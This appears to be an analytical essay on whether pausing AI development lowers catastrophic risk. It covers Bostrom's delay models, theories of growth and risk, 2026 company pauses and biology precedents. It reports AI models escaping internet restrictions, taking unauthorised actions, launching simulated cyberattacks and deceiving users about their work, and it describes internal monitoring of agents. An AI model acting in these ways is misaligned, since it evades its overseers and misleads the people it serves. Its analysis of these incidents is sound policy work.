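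Another reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations, to test how much the viewpoint matters. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the recommended wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Those people would still expect to live about 1,000 years. So a little concern for others is enough to overturn the advice to hurry.

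Another objection uses Bostrom's remark that *p* could be the share of people who die. In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Most people would find the second trade-off monstrous, and the gamble is arguably worse because it could leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replied that his fuller models account for some of what the simple one ignores, and that deliberately killing people differs morally from letting technology advance. His reply addresses the charge that he endorses murder, but not the complaint that the calculation treats extinction as no worse than a large number of deaths.

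### People who don't exist yet

If future people count, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Suppose humanity would otherwise go on to include a trillion more people. A year's delay still means about 60 million deaths, but it is now worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 60 million ÷ 1 trillion, or 0.006 percentage points, which is less than a hundredth of the earlier figure. By the same reasoning, lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify more than 160 years of delay. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified in this way.

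One of his defenders finds this repugnant, writing that the billions of people who exist become a rounding error once a calculation includes 10²³ possible people. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the numbers instead. His *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) argues that such estimates often ignore the other dangers humanity would face after surviving this one. If those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, humanity can expect to last about another 1,000 years. At 130 million births a year, about 130 billion people would be born in that time, and the break-even cut rises to about 0.04 points. If the yearly chance is 1%, the break-even cut is about 0.3 points, not far below the figure when only living people count.

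However, safe AI might remove those other dangers, and the future would then be much longer. That makes it more important to get AI right, but it is also a reason not to take too long.

### Growth and other dangers

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner develop that reason into a general theory in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). They find that if any dangerous technology already exists, the rate of progress that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Aschenbrenner put it more bluntly in an earlier essay, *The Risks of Stagnation*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

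Their argument starts with what they call state risk, the danger of being at a certain level of technology. A world that knows how to build nuclear weapons but not how to prevent their use faces some danger every year. If the danger is 0.2% a year and this stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 10%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the risk is about 5%. Growth also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more income to stay safe.

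Transition risk comes from developing something new. In their 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. They model the yearly danger as proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ* (zeta). If *ζ* is 1, going twice as fast doubles the yearly danger but halves how long it lasts, so the total danger stays the same. If *ζ* is 2, going twice as fast doubles the total, before counting any change in safety policy. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate is still above zero if there is any state risk.

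The theory is therefore a good argument against stopping all technology forever, but a much weaker one against slowing AI for a year or two. The risk people fear from AI is mainly a transition risk, and if researchers need time between steps, *ζ* is above 1. A reply titled *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that the case for faster growth probably fails if the danger from AI peaks high enough, and that people could spend a larger share of resources on safety without changing the pace of growth.

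Growing rich may not make people careful, either. In a discussion of the theory, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant pointed out that countries can spend on dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the possibility that if AI systems run the economy and their values are already fixed, nobody will adjust them once the danger becomes clear.

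*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies the same distinction to a company that pauses. The danger from taking new steps stops, but the danger from the models it already has continues. Waiting another month is worthwhile if the research done in that month removes more future danger than the month adds. For example, suppose the danger ahead is 20%, a month of research removes a fiftieth of it, and existing models add 0.1 percentage points a month. The month then removes 0.4 points and adds 0.1, so waiting lowers the overall risk. Once the danger ahead has fallen to 5%, a month removes only the 0.1 points it adds, and there is no further benefit to waiting. The paper's simple version assumes that the company later resumes at its old pace, which may be false if it has gathered more chips while waiting.

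### A pause that never ends

A temporary pause might become permanent. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even if none of them changes their mind, new people may take over before the agreed date and have their own reasons to wait, particularly if they are healthy and not very old. An exit condition that nobody could meet would also make the pause permanent.

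If safe AI would let people live enormously longer, never getting it would be almost as bad for people now alive as extinction, by Bostrom's measure. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and a one-year pause has a 5% chance of never ending. The pause would then have to lower the risk by about 4.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, compared with 0.6 if it were sure to end. Someone who only wants people to live out normal lives would worry much less about a permanent pause, because people could still do that.

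One reader thought Bostrom's model would keep postponing the launch, since anyone who ran it again a year later would get the same advice to wait. That happens only if safety research makes no progress. Otherwise the risk keeps falling towards the fixed level at which the model recommends launching.

Competition also makes a permanent pause less likely. A country that resumed development could become very rich, and many governments would probably abandon the pause before accepting the surveillance needed to stop everyone. Warnings that a pause would collapse and warnings that it would last forever can't both describe the most likely outcome. Bostrom expects rivalry to prevent endless delay in most cases, and worries most about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. This is a problem for supporters of a treaty, because the arrangement most able to secure several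 extra years is also the most likely to let the pause go on too long.

Legislators could require a fresh vote every year or two to continue the pause, so that it couldn't last through inaction alone. But a vote could also end the pause before anyone had met the exit condition, especially if the economy was weak or a rival seemed close. How strongly to guard against each mistake depends on whether it would be worse to pause too long or to resume too early. People who count only the living will usually fear an endless pause more than people who also count future generations but expect humanity to resume development eventually.

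## What recent delays have achieved

A delay is worthwhile only if it makes people safer. In 2026 the two leading American AI companies delayed their own work several times. If extra time lowers the risk, a company that delays should use the time to finish safety work it would otherwise have left undone. Its models should then behave better, or do less damage when they behave badly. Rivals should not use the same weeks to get ahead with weaker precautions. These delays were too short to test whether an extra year or two would lower the risk, but they can show whether a short delay has the effects that a longer one would need.

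| Company | What it delayed | How long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | About nine weeks from April | The model's skill at hacking |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Two incidents reported in July |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks in the summer, and longer for its largest run | The Hugging Face attack and a new model's skill at hacking |
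| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September, length not stated | An agent that got past internet restrictions |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A precaution, with no incident behind it |

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

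Organisations that could repair their own code had impressive early results. In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The Decoder reports Anthropic's counts for May, and Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard has the later ones.

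| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for one tripled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in those 23 weeks, or about 23 a week. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. That estimate is probably too high, since some of the reports are wrong or trivial, others are recent, and Anthropic misses some repairs. But Claude still finds flaws much faster than people can check them, write patches and get users to install them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

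The restriction ended long before maintainers finished the repairs. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. The White House then intervened, according to The Next Web. Eighteen days before the release, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic had said in May that it would release such a model once it had much stronger safeguards against misuse, so the condition for release didn't depend on how many flaws maintainers had repaired.

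Outsiders have questioned the figures. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, the restriction gave defenders less of an advantage, because attackers could already use equally good models. Mozilla's experience is evidence against his claim, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

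*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) is a more detailed audit by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. He found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. The ledger also listed 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Eighteen flaws had a patch before Anthropic reported them. Garrity still considers AI very useful for finding flaws, and his complaints cast doubt more on the size of the benefit than on whether it exists.

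Nobody knows how many attacks the restriction prevented. It could not have gained much time, because rivals were close behind. On 7 August, four months after the project began, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the company's Critical level for hacking.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company immediately shut down research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or reach the internet, and restarted them one by one as it made them safer. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold while staff trained smaller models to look for bad behaviour.

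OpenAI used the time to build stronger barriers between its agents and the internet and to monitor more of what the agents did. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which should alert staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, OpenAI expects staff to stop the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

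About a month later, an agent escaped again. During a training task that involved searching for information, it found a gap in the internet restrictions and sent a question to a public chatbot, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). This was far less serious than breaking into another company, but the August work should have prevented this kind of escape. That suggests a few weeks were not enough to secure even the part of the problem that looks most like ordinary engineering.

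OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman discussed the pause two months later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they said the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI made such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) adds that they think shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind less careful ones.

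There is little sign that the first pause made OpenAI's next models better behaved. On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released after that pause. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026), Astra misbehaved more often than the two models before it and launched cyberattacks by itself in simulations at a significantly higher rate. Astra might have behaved even worse without the pause. It was also more capable than the earlier models, which gave it more ways to misbehave.

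The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that this model deceived users about what it had or hadn't done more than its predecessor did. The model also carried out tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. The cancellation is the best evidence from these cases that a company will give up a product when safety tests go badly. But it didn't remove the danger inside OpenAI, since many of the agents in the year's known incidents were internal models that the company never meant to release.

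The September pause didn't keep OpenAI from reaching a higher level of capability within about two months. By November the company had produced GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model with an even lower pretraining loss.

### Anthropic's two training delays

Anthropic at first seemed to reject OpenAI's approach. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that this pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute.

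Rivals therefore responded to danger in the same way, but each reacted mainly to its own accidents. Their summer pauses probably overlapped. If each had known about the other's plans and been able to check them, both could have waited longer and lost less by doing so. Meta may have been speeding up. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration.

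During its summer pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and assigned pretraining researchers to security work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that product teams stopped developing new features and that each reassigned team had to meet specified security conditions. This was a small-scale pause with an exit condition, although Anthropic itself set the conditions and judged whether they were met.

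The delay that began in November was different because no incident forced it. Parekh explains that the staff who moved came from the teams that do most to increase capabilities. Anthropic also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It fixed 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and Claude did much of the work of finding them. Anthropic could fix these problems quickly because it owned the code and employed the engineers, whereas its reports to open-source maintainers had led to 629 patches by November. The flaws in the two totals may differ greatly in seriousness, though.

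Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that some launches slipped while the company improved its filters against misuse. She also reports that Anthropic had already said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. Amodei calls the new measures experiments, so Anthropic could drop them. The results can't be judged yet because the delay is still running and the model it affects doesn't exist.

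Much of the benefit may come from moving people to safety work, which a company can do without delaying anything. If 100 people work on safety for the six weeks of the delay, they contribute about 12 person-years of work. If they stay for a year, they contribute 100. Their work after January therefore matters more than their work before it. But the delay may have made the move easier, because fewer people were needed to prepare a training run.

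### How much goes to safety

Infobae reports that between 13 and 20 July 2026, before these transfers, Anthropic used 6% of its research computing power for safety, including alignment, interpretability and testing. Safety made up 12% of the research that AI agents helped with.

The 6% figure covers a single week, and Anthropic warns that safety research may need less computing power than training frontier models does. A team might learn a lot from reading the records of a misbehaving agent, for example, without using many chips. Still, if safety's share stayed at 6%, an extra year would give safety researchers about as much computing power as Anthropic's entire research effort uses in three weeks.

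Doubling safety researchers' share of computing power to 12% would give them the same extra computing power over a year without any delay. Capabilities research would lose only about 6% of its computing power, as its share fell from 94% to 88%. For work that depends on computing power, changing the share therefore sacrifices much less than waiting. This supports people who want companies to spend more on safety without slowing AI development, provided that safety researchers have good uses for the chips.

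Infobae also reports that Anthropic monitored more than 30,000 agents working at once on its internal platform. Monitors blocked one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 out of over a billion. A later review flagged between one and two cases per 1,000. These rates would be a useful baseline for judging a longer pause, but a drop could mean that the agents behaved better or that the monitors detected less.

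### Which work needs a delay

Some preparation takes calendar time, some needs people and chips, and some needs a better model. The cases of 2026 include all three.

| What holds the work back | Examples from 2026 | What a delay adds |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Getting volunteers to patch flaws and users to install the patches; rebuilding research systems and testing the barriers | A lot, if the work continues throughout |
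| Staff and computing power | Monitoring agents, finding flaws in a company's own systems, checking models for bad behaviour | Something, but moving people and chips can often do the same sooner |
| Access to stronger models | Finding the subtlest flaws, studying new kinds of misbehaviour, building AI that defends against other AI | Little if training stops, but a lot if the model exists and only its release waits |

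The last row shows why the Mythos Preview restriction could help at all. Anthropic let defenders start first by finishing the model and restricting who could use it. If it had postponed training instead, Mozilla would have had to wait for the model too. The drawback was that a dangerous model existed, and somebody might have stolen it.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI makes a similar argument against stopping. He calls the need to build defences against other AI the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, but adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison 2026). His argument is good for defences that need a smarter model, but weaker for software security. Anthropic reports that companies used an older public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Too few people were available to make repairs, so a smarter model that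 found thousands more flaws would have made the queue longer unless it also helped to fix them.

### Whether newer models behave better

The most important effect of a delay, what the extra safety work does to a model, is also the hardest to measure. Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, which IT之家 lists, improve by 16% from Claude Haiku 5.5 to the larger Claude Fable 5.2. Because the scores compare models of different sizes, they couldn't show what six more weeks of safety work would do to a model of a given size, even if none of the models had recognised the tests.

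The British tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest the opposite, since this more capable model did worse than its predecessors. The two sets of results come from different companies and different tests, and neither separates the effect of time from other changes.

A company could get better evidence by taking several small models and randomly choosing which ones get six extra weeks of safety work. Evaluators who didn't know which models had received the extra work could then test them all in realistic conditions. This would measure how the extra time affects ordinary deception and rule-breaking. It wouldn't show how a model would behave once it could take over, but it would remove some of the guesswork from the current debate.

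### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have paused dangerous research before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria might spread genes from tumour viruses. Scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger. Some experiments would use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules the following year.

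This is an encouraging precedent for a short pause. Scientists paused for about seven months, used the time to agree on safeguards, and then went back to work. However, the danger turned out to be smaller than many had feared, and the authorities later relaxed the rules, so we can't infer from the lack of a disaster how much risk the pause removed. Pausing was also much easier for these scientists than it would be for AI companies. There were few laboratories, most depended on public money, and nobody expected to lose a market worth trillions of dollars by waiting.

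The other pause was much longer, at 38 months. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This affected 21 projects, though officials later allowed ten to continue. Funding resumed in December 2017 with a new procedure for deciding which risky proposals to fund, but the pause produced no method for making an enhanced virus harmless. It also bound only people who took federal money, so a similar rule would do little to stop AI companies, which can pay for their own research.

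Both pauses ended with rules that let research resume, but other halts have gone differently. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, and the Soviet Union started again in 1961. Two years later the three countries signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its older reactors, which became part of a decision to give up nuclear power altogether. These cases show that a temporary halt can collapse or become permanent, but they are too few, and the technologies too different, to estimate how likely either outcome would be for an AI pause.

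### What experts expect

Surveys give better evidence of whether AI researchers want slower progress than of how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster progress and 27% the current speed. These answers predate the incidents of 2026. The question was also about overall optimism, so someone could prefer faster progress while believing that it raised the risk of catastrophe.

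Forecasts of the risk with and without a delay are rarer and mostly come from individuals. Christiano, for example, hoped for a tenfold cut in risk, while one of his readers was much more pessimistic. They assumed different measures, so their views are not directly comparable.

A useful survey would have to specify why human-level AI arrived late. If the technology proved difficult, researchers might also have more warning and approach human-level AI more slowly, so a forecaster could reasonably expect a two-year delay to lower the risk. The same forecaster could reasonably expect a two-year delay to raise the risk if it happened because one country had paused, since a less careful rival might then be in front. The survey should also include separate questions about a pause by one company, by the United States, and by every country with a serious chance of building such AI.

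### Findings that would change the case

Embedded evaluators could provide some of the necessary evidence within months by comparing a company's safety work, models and internal incidents before and after a delay. The most useful findings would be those that both sides had agreed in advance to accept as evidence.

| What to examine | A finding that would favour longer delays | A finding that would count against them |
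|---|---|---|
| Use of the time | Safety's share of staff and computing power rises well above its July level and stays there | Staff return to capabilities as soon as training resumes |
| Results of the work | Evaluators confirm repairs and find that models of similar ability behave better after a delay | Extra weeks make no difference, or models only get better at recognising tests |
| Progress after the delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive later by most of the length of the pause | The next model is as capable as it would have been without the pause |
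| Rivals | Other companies match the delay or adopt equally good safeguards | A less careful company takes the lead |
| Need for extra time | Safety problems grow with capability faster than researchers can fix them | Several more generations become safer at the usual pace, even in tests they can't recognise |

A result in one row can change how we should interpret another. If safety work improved a lot during a delay but a reckless rival overtook the company, that would weaken the case for delaying alone and strengthen the case for an agreement. If extra weeks produced no improvement because researchers were waiting for better models, a pause before training would look worse than a delay in release. Anthropic's decision in January will be an early test. If the company says which safety goals it met, lets its evaluators check them, and extends the delay if it missed any, outsiders will learn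 more from those six weeks than from any of its earlier pauses.
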